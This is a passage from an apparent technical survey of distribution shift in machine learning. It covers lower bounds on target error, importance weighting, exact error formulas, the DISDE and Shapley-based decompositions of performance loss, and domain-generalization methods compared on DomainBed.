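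The proof uses the two-label argument in a setting where source and target look nearly identical. The inputs are closely packed, numbered points on a line, with source inputs on the odd points and target inputs on the even ones. Any stretch of the line holds almost the same share of the source inputs as of the target inputs, so simple models can barely tell the two apart and the divergence is close to zero. Every source label is 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no input occurs in both populations, so none has two different labels. The learner's data is the same in both cases, so its error rates on the two possible targets add up to 100%.

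For small λ, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues confine the target population to a narrow part of the line that contains little of the source population. Some model does well on both populations whatever the target labels are, because mistakes on source points in that part add little to its source error. But the source data aren't enough to identify that model.

Labels in real problems don't usually alternate between neighbouring points. But that similar inputs have similar labels is an additional assumption, and people often credit covariate shift for results that depend on it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when there are many more possible inputs than samples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both the training and target samples, so almost any set of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Census records with enough columns are an example, since few people match on every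 one.

Later work found a larger role for unlabelled data. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about the two populations, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled source sample can stay at its usual size.

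*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) applies the two-label argument to changes over time. It considers a model trained only in calm periods, when each period has some probability of being followed by a crisis. If, for example, that probability is 10% and 40% of crisis inputs are of a kind that never occurs in calm periods, then an expected 4% of the next period's inputs are of that unseen kind. Every learner then has a worst-case excess error of at least 2 percentage points, however many calm periods it was trained on.

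Poudel states the floor as the probability of a crisis times half the divergence, which would be 4 points here. The proof supports only half of that, because it gives the unseen input a crisis share of 2ρ and then treats half the divergence as ρ, when the paper defines it as 2ρ. This mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that data from calm periods alone can never remove the floor. Once the training data include some crisis periods, the worst-case excess shrinks as the sample grows.

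Poudel also tried to predict how much less accurate forecasts of ten stock indices' daily direction would become, using prices from 2000 to 2025. A classifier could separate calm from crisis days almost perfectly, but a penalty calculated from the training period alone had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the later change in error, because crises were too rare to estimate how often future ones would occur. The correlation was 0.73 when the penalty used the true share of crisis days in the later period. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the change in error is calculated using the same share.

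### When weighting removes the excess

Design can do much more if every kind of target input occurs in the source and the relation of Y to X is the same. In that case,

$$E_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)] = E_P\left[ \frac{Q(X)}{P(X)} \, \ell(f(X), Y) \right]$$

so reweighting lets a team minimise the target error using source labels alone. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, treats this as a special case of domain adaptation with the same labelling function in both domains and the inputs of one contained in those of the other. With unlimited source data and a known ratio, only one target is possible, and the design limit is zero.

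An example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues shows how much weighting the source data can help. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The available models can only predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which is wrong on about 10% of the source, whereas predicting 1 everywhere would be wrong on about 20%. The trained model therefore predicts 0 on the whole target and is always wrong there. With weighting, only source inputs above 0.9 count in training, so the model predicts 1 on the target and is always right, without any new labels.

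Now suppose the target labels for inputs between 0.9 and 1 are 0, so that the relation of Y to X has changed. Ordinary training then has no target error, and weighted training gets every target case wrong. The source sample and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both situations, so no procedure that uses only these data can choose correctly between weighted and ordinary training in both. A few target labels for inputs in that range would be enough to choose correctly.

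Weighting mattered so much in this example because no threshold could fit the source labels everywhere. A model that can represent the true relation needs no weighting if it has enough data. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides, presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues for parametric models of this kind. Under covariate shift, and some technical conditions, ordinary maximum likelihood on n source examples has a target excess of the order of

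$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_Q I_P^{-1})}{n}$$

where I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much source and target examples reveal about the parameters. For a straight line through the origin with constant noise, the trace is the average squared input in the target divided by that in the source. If target inputs are typically three times as far from zero, the excess is nine times as large as without a shift, and nine times as many source examples would make up for it. More data from the source is enough here, unlike in the two-label case, because the source already contains information about everything the model must learn.

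### Exact formulas under covariate shift

A worst-case bound covers every target distribution in some set, including contrived ones. Some researchers instead fix one source and one target distribution and calculate the average error exactly, so they can see how a particular design change affects the loss.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, start with linear regression. The outcome is a linear function of d Gaussian inputs plus noise of variance σ², and there are m training examples, with m greater than d + 1. Along each principal direction i, the inputs have variance $v_i$ in training and $r_i$ in the target. The average squared error on the target, leaving out noise in the test outcomes, is

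$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{d}{m - d - 1} \cdot \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{r_i}{v_i}$$

The table compares three targets with the same total variance, using 100 inputs, 301 examples and σ² = 1. The training variance is 1.5 in half the directions and 0.5 in the other half.

| Target | Variance where training variance is 1.5 | Variance where training variance is 0.5 | Squared error, 301 examples | Squared error, 601 examples |
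|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Harder | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Easier | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

A shift raises error if the target data vary more in directions that the training data hardly covered, and lowers it if they vary more in directions that the training data covered well.

Tripuraneni and colleagues then study random-feature regression, which passes the inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and trains only the final linear layer. This is a rough model of a wide neural network, and adding random features changes only its design. When the features outnumber the training examples and there is no penalty on the weights, adding more features never raises the target error or widens the gap in error between a harder and an easier target. The first condition matters because the error peaks when there are about as many features as examples,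 so enlarging a small model may at first make it worse.

In the same regime, target error changes linearly with source error as the number of features varies. The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. Results for image classifiers fit this pattern. A one-point gain in accuracy on ImageNet was accompanied by a gain of about 1.4 points on a greyscale version and 0.95 points on a set of pictures whose labels people agreed on.

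These results are consistent with the design limit. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the training data vary at least slightly in every direction, so nothing in the target is wholly new, and they average over randomly drawn labelling rules instead of using the worst one. They also require the source and target to have the same total variance. When label noise is high, an easier shift can raise the error.

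Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, cover the case where some directions are missing. Kernel regression predicts from similarities between inputs, and very wide neural networks behave like it under some conditions. The paper's error formula contains an overlap matrix, which describes how the model's basis functions vary and correlate under the target distribution. This matrix determines whether a shift raises or lowers the error. They confirmed that both can happen on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines by searching for the test distributions with the lowest and highest predicted error. Error was lower on the best distribution than on a test set matched to the training data, and higher on the worst. Experiments with kernel regression and trained networks agreed with the predictions, although the statistical-physics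 method behind the formula is not fully rigorous.

They also trained a linear model whose outcome depended on 60 directions, 40 with large coefficients and 20 with small ones. When the training data varied in all 60 directions, the error fell to zero as the sample grew. When the data varied in only some of them, some error remained however large the sample was. With their coefficients, the directions missing from the data account for about 0.5% of the outcome's variance if the data cover all 40 directions with large coefficients, and about 25% if they cover only 30 of those. This is the two-label argument applied to numerical outcomes. If a coefficient could equally be +b or −b and the data don't show which, the safest guess is 0, which still leaves a squared error proportional to b².

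With fewer than 60 examples, training on only the 40 important directions gave a lower error than training on all 60, because the model had less to learn. A team that can collect only a few examples may therefore do better with narrow data, even though broad data would give a lower error with enough examples.

A straight-line relation between source and target error can hide such a floor. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, analyse linear regression in which source and target inputs lie in different subspaces. Suppose the target subspace contains the source subspace and some extra directions. With unlimited source data and a penalty that shrinks the coefficients by a factor α, the two errors are

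$$R_P = (1 - \alpha)^2 \lVert \beta_P \rVert^2 + \sigma_P^2, \qquad R_Q = (1 - \alpha)^2 \lVert \beta_P \rVert^2 + \lVert \beta_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \sigma_Q^2$$

up to an additive constant that no choice of α affects. Here $\beta_P$ is the part of the true coefficients that lies in the source subspace, $\beta_{\text{new}}$ is the part in the extra directions, and the σ² terms are noise. As the team tunes the penalty, the two errors fall together along a perfect line, so source error is an excellent guide to the best setting. The term $\lVert \beta_{\text{new}} \rVert^2$ stays where it is throughout.

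### A bound that covers both kinds of shift

The older bounds handle missing support poorly. For example, one version replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules at the same input. If an input never occurs in the source, the source rule can take any value there, which leaves the term undetermined.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid this by comparing labels at nearby inputs. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the source inputs onto the target inputs, where the cost is the distance moved. A small entropy term makes the solution unique. The resulting plan pairs each source input mostly with target inputs close to it. For a model f,

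$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + L_f L'_{\ell} \, S_{\text{cov}} + L_{\ell} \, S_{\text{con}}$$

$S_{\text{cov}}$ is the cost of the transport plan, and $S_{\text{con}}$ is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs. $L_f$ is the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. The other two constants are the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction and in the label. The bound applies to regression and multiclass classification, and it allows noisy labels.

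Chen and Xia give estimators for both shift terms. Optimal transport between two samples tends to exaggerate the distance between populations when there are many features, so they subtract the distance measured between two halves of the same sample. Estimating $S_{\text{con}}$ requires labelled target examples, so the method can't replace such examples.

The bound was tested on data about the stability of mutated enzymes. A small neural network was trained on the largest enzyme family in a public competition and applied to 179 other families. The estimated bound followed the actual error closely across families and was usually a little above it. The Ben-David bound typically does far worse, but a team that already has labelled target examples could estimate the error directly from them. The bound would add to that estimate only through its separate terms for the two kinds of shift, which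 need careful interpretation.

### Why an upper bound does not divide the blame

The sizes of the divergence and λ in a bound do not measure how much of the loss comes from the inputs and how much from the labels. The two-group example from the previous section, in which the model does worse on group B, illustrates this. Suppose the inputs within each group have the same distribution in both populations, and the model class contains two models that disagree on exactly the cases in B. Half the divergence is then 60 points, because B's share rises from 10% to 70%. The best model has 5.3% error on the source and 7.1% on the target, so λ, their sum, is 12.4 points.

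| | Points |
|---|---|
| Source error | 6.5 |
| Half the divergence | 60.0 |
| λ | 12.4 |
| Upper bound on target error | 78.9 |
| Actual target error | 15.5 |

The actual rise is 9 points, so the 60 and the 12.4 can't both be shares of it. Here λ doesn't indicate a conditional shift, since the relation of Y to X is the same in both populations. It is above zero because some cases are hard for every model. The divergence and λ would be the same for any other model in the class, good or bad. If the team considered a richer class, the divergence could rise and λ could fall while the model in use and its errors stayed the same.

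Chen and Xia's terms have a similar problem. Suppose every source input is 0, every target input is 1, the outcome always equals the input, and the model predicts exactly that. The model makes no errors in either population, and the relation of Y to X has not changed. Yet $S_{\text{cov}}$ is 1 because the inputs moved by 1, and $S_{\text{con}}$ is also 1 because the paired outcomes differ by 1. With absolute error as the loss, the bound is 2. Label noise can also inflate the estimate of $S_{\text{con}}$. If outcomes are fair coin tosses in both populations, paired outcomes differ half the time, so the estimate is 0.5 when the true value is 0.

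Even an exact formula for the rise in error may not show how much of it comes from the data and how much from the model. When only the mix of two groups changes, Poudel's identity gives the rise as the change in one group's share times the difference between the model's error rates on the two groups. In the example, B's share rises by 0.6 and the model's error rate is 15 points higher on B, so the rise is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. The change in share comes from the data, and the difference in error rates depends partly on the model. Because the two are multiplied, the whole rise would vanish if either were zero, so it makes no sense to ask how many of the 9 points come from each.

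Poudel recommends changing the mix of training data rather than the architecture. Evaluating the same model on a source that is 70% group B would bring the rise in error to zero, but only because the source error would increase to 15.5%. Target error falls only if training on more B cases makes the model better at B. Even if the model became as good at B as any model can be, its error would still be 1.8 points higher on the target than on the original source, which is the amount the previous section attributed to difficulty.

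## Finding which change in the data causes the loss

A team with some labelled target cases can keep the model fixed, change the data in stages, and calculate how much of the rise in error comes from each change. The terms of an upper bound don't give these shares. Cai and colleagues' method, Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE), divides the rise into parts due to familiar inputs on which the model does badly, a changed relation of Y to X, and inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

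### The shared distribution and the three terms

Write $r_P(x)$ for the model's average loss on source cases with input x, and $r_Q(x)$ for its average loss on target cases with the same input. If $r_Q(x)$ is higher, the relation of Y to X has changed at x in a way that hurts this model. The comparison only makes sense for inputs that occur in both populations. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared input distribution S with density

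$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

where p and q are the input densities of source and target. It is high where both densities are high, and zero where either is zero. Nobody collects data from S, which serves only as common ground for the comparison. The rise in error is then

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{E_S[r_P] - E_P[r_P]}_{\text{more hard inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[r_Q] - E_S[r_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

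The source error is $E_P[r_P]$ and the target error is $E_Q[r_Q]$. Each of the two averages over S is added once and subtracted once, so the three terms sum to the increase in error from source to target.

In the two-group example, group B is 10% of the source and 70% of the target, and the formula makes it 28% of S. The model is wrong on 5% of A and 20% of B in all three distributions, so its error under S is 0.72 × 5% + 0.28 × 20% = 9.2%, compared with 6.5% on the source and 15.5% on the target. The term for more hard inputs is therefore 9.2 − 6.5 = 2.7 points, the term for a changed relation is 0, and the term for new inputs is 15.5 − 9.2 = 6.3 points. The term for new inputs covers any input that is relatively more common in the target than in S, so it includes B even though B occurs in the source.

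### Estimating the terms

The two averages over S are the only difficult part, since S has no sample of its own. The procedure reweights the samples from P and Q instead:

1. Pool the inputs from both populations and train a classifier to tell source from target. Its output π(x) is the estimated probability that a case with input x came from the target.
2. Let α be the target's share of the pooled cases, and give source and target cases the weights

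$$w_P = \frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}, \qquad w_Q = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

3. Take the weighted average loss of the source cases, which estimates $E_S[r_P]$, and of the target cases, which estimates $E_S[r_Q]$.
4. Take the ordinary average loss in each sample, and subtract each of the four averages from the next.
5. Repeat the calculation on resampled data to get intervals.

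When the source and target samples are the same size, the weights are proportional to π for source cases and 1 − π for target cases. A source case counts for more if it looks like a target case, and a target case counts for more if it looks like a source case. Unlike these weights, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) used in ordinary reweighting grows without limit as an input becomes rarer in the source.

Both the model and the classifier need testing on cases outside their training data, or overfitting will look like shift. Cai and colleagues split the data into folds and, for each fold, use a classifier trained on the others. They prove that confidence intervals built by repeatedly drawing half the data without replacement are valid in large samples, provided the classifier's estimates converge fast enough. The ordinary bootstrap gave similar standard errors, and they recommend it for routine use, although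 they only conjecture that it is valid here.

### The suggested remedies and the employment experiments

Each term has a suggested remedy. If more hard inputs account for most of the loss and the relation is stable, a team can reweight its source data or use another domain adaptation method. If the relation has changed, the team may need enough target labels to train a new model, or new features that make the relation stable again. If the loss comes from new inputs, the team can label more of them, for instance by surveying people in Maryland from demographic groups that are rare in West Virginia. Only the remedy for hard inputs is a matter of model design. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to panels of language models that stand in for consumers. If a changed relation causes most of the loss, matching the panel's demographics to the target population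 will not fix its answers.

Cai and colleagues tested the diagnosis on the three employment shifts described earlier. They had built the shifts themselves, so they knew the right answers. The table gives each term in percentage points, with its bootstrap standard error in brackets.

| Training data | More hard inputs | Changed relation | New inputs | Remedy tried | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
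| West Virginia, no education column | 0.78 (0.66) | 6.29 (0.97) | 1.35 (0.68) | Education column | 61% → 70% |
| Nobody over 25 | 0.23 (0.38) | −0.01 (0.43) | 17.21 (0.33) | New samples, all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.03 (0.79) | 0.27 (0.97) | 5.15 (0.64) | Reweighting | 69% → 80% |

DISDE correctly separated the changed relation from the changes in inputs every time, but it was less reliable for choosing a remedy. When young people were only over-represented, Cai and colleagues took the term for hard inputs as a sign that reweighting might be enough, because it was larger than in the experiment with nobody over 25. But the term for new inputs was still more than twice as large as the term for hard inputs, so a team that acted on the largest term would have paid for a survey it didn't need.

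Reweighting also gained 11 points when the total loss was only about 7.5, so a remedy can gain more than was lost. This is probably because the model was a random forest with trees only two levels deep. Such a simple model may be unable to fit young and old people at once, in which case the weights determine which group it fits, as in the threshold example of the previous section.

With nobody over 25 in the training data, new samples recovered only 7 of the 17 points. The other ten can't be attributed to older people being harder to predict, since the reweighted model reached 80% on the general population. The domain classifier in that experiment relied most on age, so a team would know whom to survey.

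These are three planted shifts in one dataset. A later benchmark applies DISDE to 169 census and traffic shifts.

### Why adversarial training did not help on satellite images

DISDE also works with any summary of the inputs in place of X, such as the features inside a neural network. Cai and colleagues used this to study domain-adversarial training (DANN), the feature-matching method from the previous section, on the task of classifying land and building use in satellite images. The source images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the two sets have different mixes of world regions. Although DANN also trained on unlabelled target images, it did no better on the target than ERM.

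For each network, they trained a logistic regression on the features from its second-to-last layer to tell source from target. The losses, in points of accuracy, were as follows.

| | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| More hard features | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation of label to features | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| New features | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN cut the loss from shifted features from 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended. But the same features now went with different labels in source and target, which caused a loss of 5.3 points. The standard errors are 0.4 points or less, so chance doesn't explain the contrast. This is a real case of the problem in the earlier example by Zhao and colleagues, where the features matched perfectly but their labels were reversed.

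Both networks used the same photographs and labels, so the 5.3 points come from the features that DANN learned and don't show that the relation between images and land use changed over the years. Going back to ERM would remove those 5.3 points, though not the whole loss. A team that saw only the DANN column might start labelling new satellite images instead.

### Shapley values over a causal graph

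Two kinds of change explain the loss only coarsely when a hospital records dozens of variables. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) divide the loss among the mechanisms that generate the data. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, which is its distribution given its direct causes. For example, one factor might be the distribution of age, and another the distribution of vital signs given age.

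For any set C of factors, let v(C) be the rise in error if only those factors changed to their target versions. Importance weighting of the source data gives an estimate of v(C). The order of the changes matters, so the method averages over all orders, which gives each factor its Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to share a joint result. With n factors in the set N, the share of factor d is

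$$\text{share}(d) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{d\}} \binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1} \big[ v(C \cup \{d\}) - v(C) \big]$$

In the earlier variant of the two-group example, where the relation also changes and the model errs on 30% of B in the target, the error rises by 16 points to 22.5%. Changing only the mix of groups adds 9 points, and changing only the relation adds 1, because B is rare in the source. The relation adds 1 point if it changes first and 7 if it changes last. Its Shapley value is 4 points, which leaves 12 for the mix. DISDE attributes 2.8 points to the changed relation, because B makes up 28% of S. Under both methods the contributions add up to 16 points, and neither estimate of the relation's contribution is more correct.

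The causal graph matters because different changes in the data can cause the same loss. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that predicts Y as φX. If X causes Y and the mean of X moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, the squared error rises by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2 - \mu_1^2)$. The error rises by the same amount if Y causes X and the mean of Y makes the same move. Or suppose a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms as before. The mix of symptoms across patients changes, and so does the chance of disease given any set of symptoms, so DISDE may show both an input shift and a changed relation. If the graph has an arrow from disease to symptoms, the whole loss is attributed to the change in the disease's frequency.

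In their main test, a model predicted deaths in intensive care. The researchers trained it on data from four hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing many of the older patients to create a known shift, and applied it to four hospitals in the South. They had only 250 Southern patients. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.0366, and age accounted for 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%. The researchers then added older patients from the Midwest and retrained the model. This cut the rise by 36.6% and did better than training on the 250 Southern patients, alone or merged with the original data.

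So the best data to collect was more source data of the right kind, at least when there were so few target records. The reduction was also larger than the share of the loss attributed to age, so these shares, like DISDE's terms, don't predict how much a remedy will help.

On the Camelyon17 hospital images, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the performance loss between hospitals to differences in the images, and little to differences in how labels relate to images. They note that this fits earlier reports that using unlabelled target images improved performance on the same dataset. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the approach to outlining structures in medical scans. It estimates, for example, how performance would change if only the annotation protocol differed and the scanner settings stayed the same.

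The method needs a correct graph with every variable observed, so it can't handle a hidden cause like the missing education column. It also requires that every value a factor takes in the target data occur in the source data. Training data with nobody over 25 fails that condition when the target includes older people, whereas DISDE attributes the loss on older people to new inputs.

### Going down to single variables

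*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need a graph. It first divides the variables into a baseline group, such as demographics, and the rest. It then splits the loss into parts due to a change in the baseline variables, a change in the other variables given the baseline, and a change in the outcome given both. Finally, it divides each of the last two parts among individual variables.

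For the outcome, let Δ(x) be the change in the model's loss at input x when the relation changes fully. Let $\Delta_s(x)$ be the change if the relation could shift only through a chosen set s of variables. The set scores

$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{E_Q\big[(\Delta_s(X) - \Delta(X))^2\big]}{E_Q\big[\Delta(X)^2\big]}$$

which is 1 if those variables explain the whole pattern of change across inputs. Shapley values then turn the scores of sets into scores for variables, with confidence intervals.

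One of their cases is a model that predicts which patients will return to Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% for patients in general to 53% for those with heart failure, mostly because the inputs differed. The average of nearly every variable had changed, so a routine drift check would have flagged almost all of them, but the decomposition singled out two diagnoses related to drugs and to substance use. Clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients report current or past substance use. Singh and colleagues suggest reweighting on those two diagnoses along with care programmes for substance use, but they don't report testing either.

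In another case, the accuracy of a model that predicts who has public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The relation between the variables and coverage had changed, and income contributed far more than any other variable. Revising the model around the highest-ranked variables worked as well as or better than using those from a simpler ranking, which is some evidence that the ranking helps in repairing models.

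The method can't break down a change in the baseline variables, and it needs source and target inputs to overlap. The scores also depend on which variables are included, so the method will attribute the effect of an unrecorded cause to the recorded variables that act as proxies for it. Later methods narrow the search in other ways. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first looks for subgroups with a large loss, then for the variables that explain it. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of features through which updating the source model would recover the lost performance, and is designed for small target samples. According to *ShapShift* (2026), earlier methods either relied on assumptions about causes, the structure of the shift or the domain, or gave only a coarse breakdown.

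### What the terms depend on

Other formulas for S also put weight only where source and target overlap. One uses the smaller of the two densities. Another uses their sum but drops any input for which the smaller density is less than some fraction of the larger. The table applies these formulas to the two-group example in which the model errs on 30% of group B in the target.

| Shared distribution | Share of B | More hard inputs | Changed relation | New inputs |
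|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq/(p + q) | 28% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Smaller density | 25% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 11.3 |
| Sum, cut-off at 0.1 | 40% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Sum, cut-off at 0.2 | 0% | −1.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 |

All four rows describe the same model and data. With the higher cut-off, B drops out of S, and the loss from the changed relation is counted in the term for new inputs. In the employment experiments, Cai and colleagues found that pq/(p + q) and the smaller density led to similar conclusions. They advise against the cut-off version because its results depend on where the cut-off is set. They also advise against a formula that minimises the worst-case variance, because it gave a misleading answer when young people were over-represented.

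Even the standard formula can underestimate the error from a changed relation. In this example, the new relation adds 7 points to the target error, because the model's error rate rises by 10 points in a group that makes up 70% of the target. DISDE attributes 2.8 of those 7 points to the changed relation and the other 4.2 to new inputs.

The choice of features matters at least as much. When the education column is included, the difference between West Virginia and Maryland is mostly a change in the inputs rather than in the relation between inputs and outcome. But adding columns can cause problems. If a column identifies the dataset, as a date does when the samples come from different years, the classifier can separate source from target perfectly, and the two datasets have no comparable cases. Cai and colleagues suggest checking the classifier's confidence to detect this. If the overlap is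 small, the averages over S are noisy because they depend on only a few cases.

DISDE also needs enough target labels. With 200, the target error in the earlier example was uncertain by about five points either way, which would be too imprecise to reliably measure a term of two or three points. DISDE can only divide averages, so it doesn't apply directly to the error of the worst-off group.

A fault in the data can look like a shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a service. When a join between two tables fails, active customers appear to have no activity. The relation between recorded activity and leaving changes, even though customers behave as before. The remedy here is to repair the join, but the observed data alone don't show which mechanism changed.

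### Why a split by cause is not a split between design and data

DISDE uses only the inputs and the losses of the model in use, so it gives the same terms for any two situations where these match, even if the situations need different remedies. In the original two-group example, the terms are 2.7, 0 and 6.3 points. The source may hold thousands of B cases and the model may be too simple to fit both groups, in which case reweighting or a richer model could bring the error on B down from 20% to 8%. But the source may instead hold only twenty B cases, too few for any method to learn the rule, in which case the team has to label more.

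The boundary between the two input terms is a weak guide for the same reason. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting for one and collecting data for the other, but they also say that assigning an input to one or the other may not be meaningful, and advise treating the two as similar in practice. The choice between design and data therefore remains open for any loss that comes from the inputs.

A changed relation doesn't always require target labels either. Suppose a model predicts 1 for a group in which 90% of source cases but only 60% of target cases have that label. Its error rises from 10% to 40%, and all 30 points come from the changed relation. But 1 is still the best prediction for the group, so more target labels would not lower the error, and only a new feature could. Labels help when the best prediction changes, as it did between West Virginia and Maryland in the earlier example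 with invented numbers.

To separate out how hard each population is to predict, Cai and colleagues apply the same three steps to excess error, which is the model's error minus that of an "oracle" trained on that population. They took an employment model trained on people of all ages and compared its performance on those aged 25 or under (P) with its performance on those aged 18 or over (Q). The shared inputs are people aged 18 to 25, whose employment is hard to predict because some are still studying. Accuracy fell from P to the shared group and rose from there to Q, so the term for new inputs appeared to show an improvement. But excess error rose in both steps. Although the model was more accurate on older adults, it was further from the oracle's accuracy on them.

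The remedy was a better design, even though this result would be a reason to collect more data on older adults according to the list of remedies. The model had already trained on the same records as both oracles, but it had to fit everyone at once and used trees two levels deep, while the oracles used trees six levels deep.

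## What changes to the model have achieved on fixed data

The employment model at the end of the previous section needed deeper trees rather than more records. For more than a decade, researchers have looked for training methods that would make a network more accurate on data from a new hospital, a new camera or a new style of picture, also without more data. Most of these methods keep the source data and change the training objective.

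### What each family of methods assumes

Importance weighting, introduced earlier, minimises a weighted average of the source losses:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

Weighting works only if the relation of Y to X is stable and the source data covers every kind of input found in the target, and even then the weights reduce precision. With the weights of 1/3 and 7 from the two-group example, 1,000 source examples give about as much precision as 200 from the target, according to a standard approximation for the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. Weighting also does little for a network big enough to fit every training example, because a loss of zero on each example stays zero under any weights.

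Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the error on the worst training domain instead of the average:

$$\min_f \; \max_d \; R_d(f)$$

Group DRO, a common version, gives more weight during training to domains with larger errors. If the target is a mixture of the training domains, its error can't exceed the highest error among them, so reducing that maximum lowers the upper bound on the target's error. This bound no longer holds when the target contains inputs that no training domain had. DRO can also fail when one domain is simply noisy, as in Agarwal and Zhang's fair-coin example.

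Alignment methods add a penalty when a network's internal features look different across training domains. CORAL compares their means $\mu_d$ and covariances $C_d$:

$$\min_f \; \sum_d R_d(f) + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \big( \lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'} \rVert_F^2 \big)$$

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) has the same aim. Both methods assume that features which match across the training domains will also match in the target domain and correspond to the same labels there. This assumption fails when a disease is three times as common at the target hospital as at the training hospitals, and it failed on the satellite images in the previous section.

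Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features φ on which one classifier w is the best choice in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \; \sum_d R_d(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_d(w' \circ \phi) \;\text{ for every } d$$

Suppose the shape of a coloured digit indicates the right label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour does so 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in a second of the same size, and 10% in the target. Colour is right for 85% of the training data, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) relies on it and performs very poorly on the target. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) rejects colour because the probability of a label given the colour differs between the two training domains, so no single classifier that uses colour is best in both. IRM uses shape instead and is right 75% of the time on the target. But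 if colour had been right 85% of the time in both training domains, nothing in the data would have led IRM to reject it. IRM also assumes that some rule for predicting the label holds in every domain, which is false for food stamps if each state sets its own eligibility rules.

Augmentation trains on randomly altered copies t(x) of each input and keeps the label:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i E_t\big[\ell(f(t(x_i)), y_i)\big]$$

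Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as removing features. A network trained on enough greyscale copies of its images can no longer depend on colour, which helps if colour was a shortcut but hurts if the task is to tell ripe fruit from unripe. Mixup, a related method, trains on blends of two examples and their labels.

Weight averaging trains the network with the same loss but uses the average of its parameters over many training steps, $\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \theta_t$. The average is meant to lie in a broad region of low loss, where a modest change in the data raises the error only a little. Averaging fails when the networks at all of these steps have learned the same shortcut, because the averaged network will usually have learned it too.

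### DomainBed

Papers on most of these methods reported gains over ERM, but they used different networks, data splits and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare nine methods, including ERM, on seven image datasets under the same conditions. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 randomly chosen settings for each method. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

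One of the datasets is PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) lists DomainBed's scores on PACS as 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM and 86.2% for CORAL. The first release of DomainBed gave 85.7%, 84.4% and 86.0%, with standard errors of 0.5, 1.1 and 0.2 points, so CORAL's small lead over ERM could be chance. The table shows more results from that release. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings by accuracy on held-out source examples for the first four columns of figures, and by accuracy on labelled target examples for the last.

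| Accuracy on the unseen domain (%) | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO | ERM, settings chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
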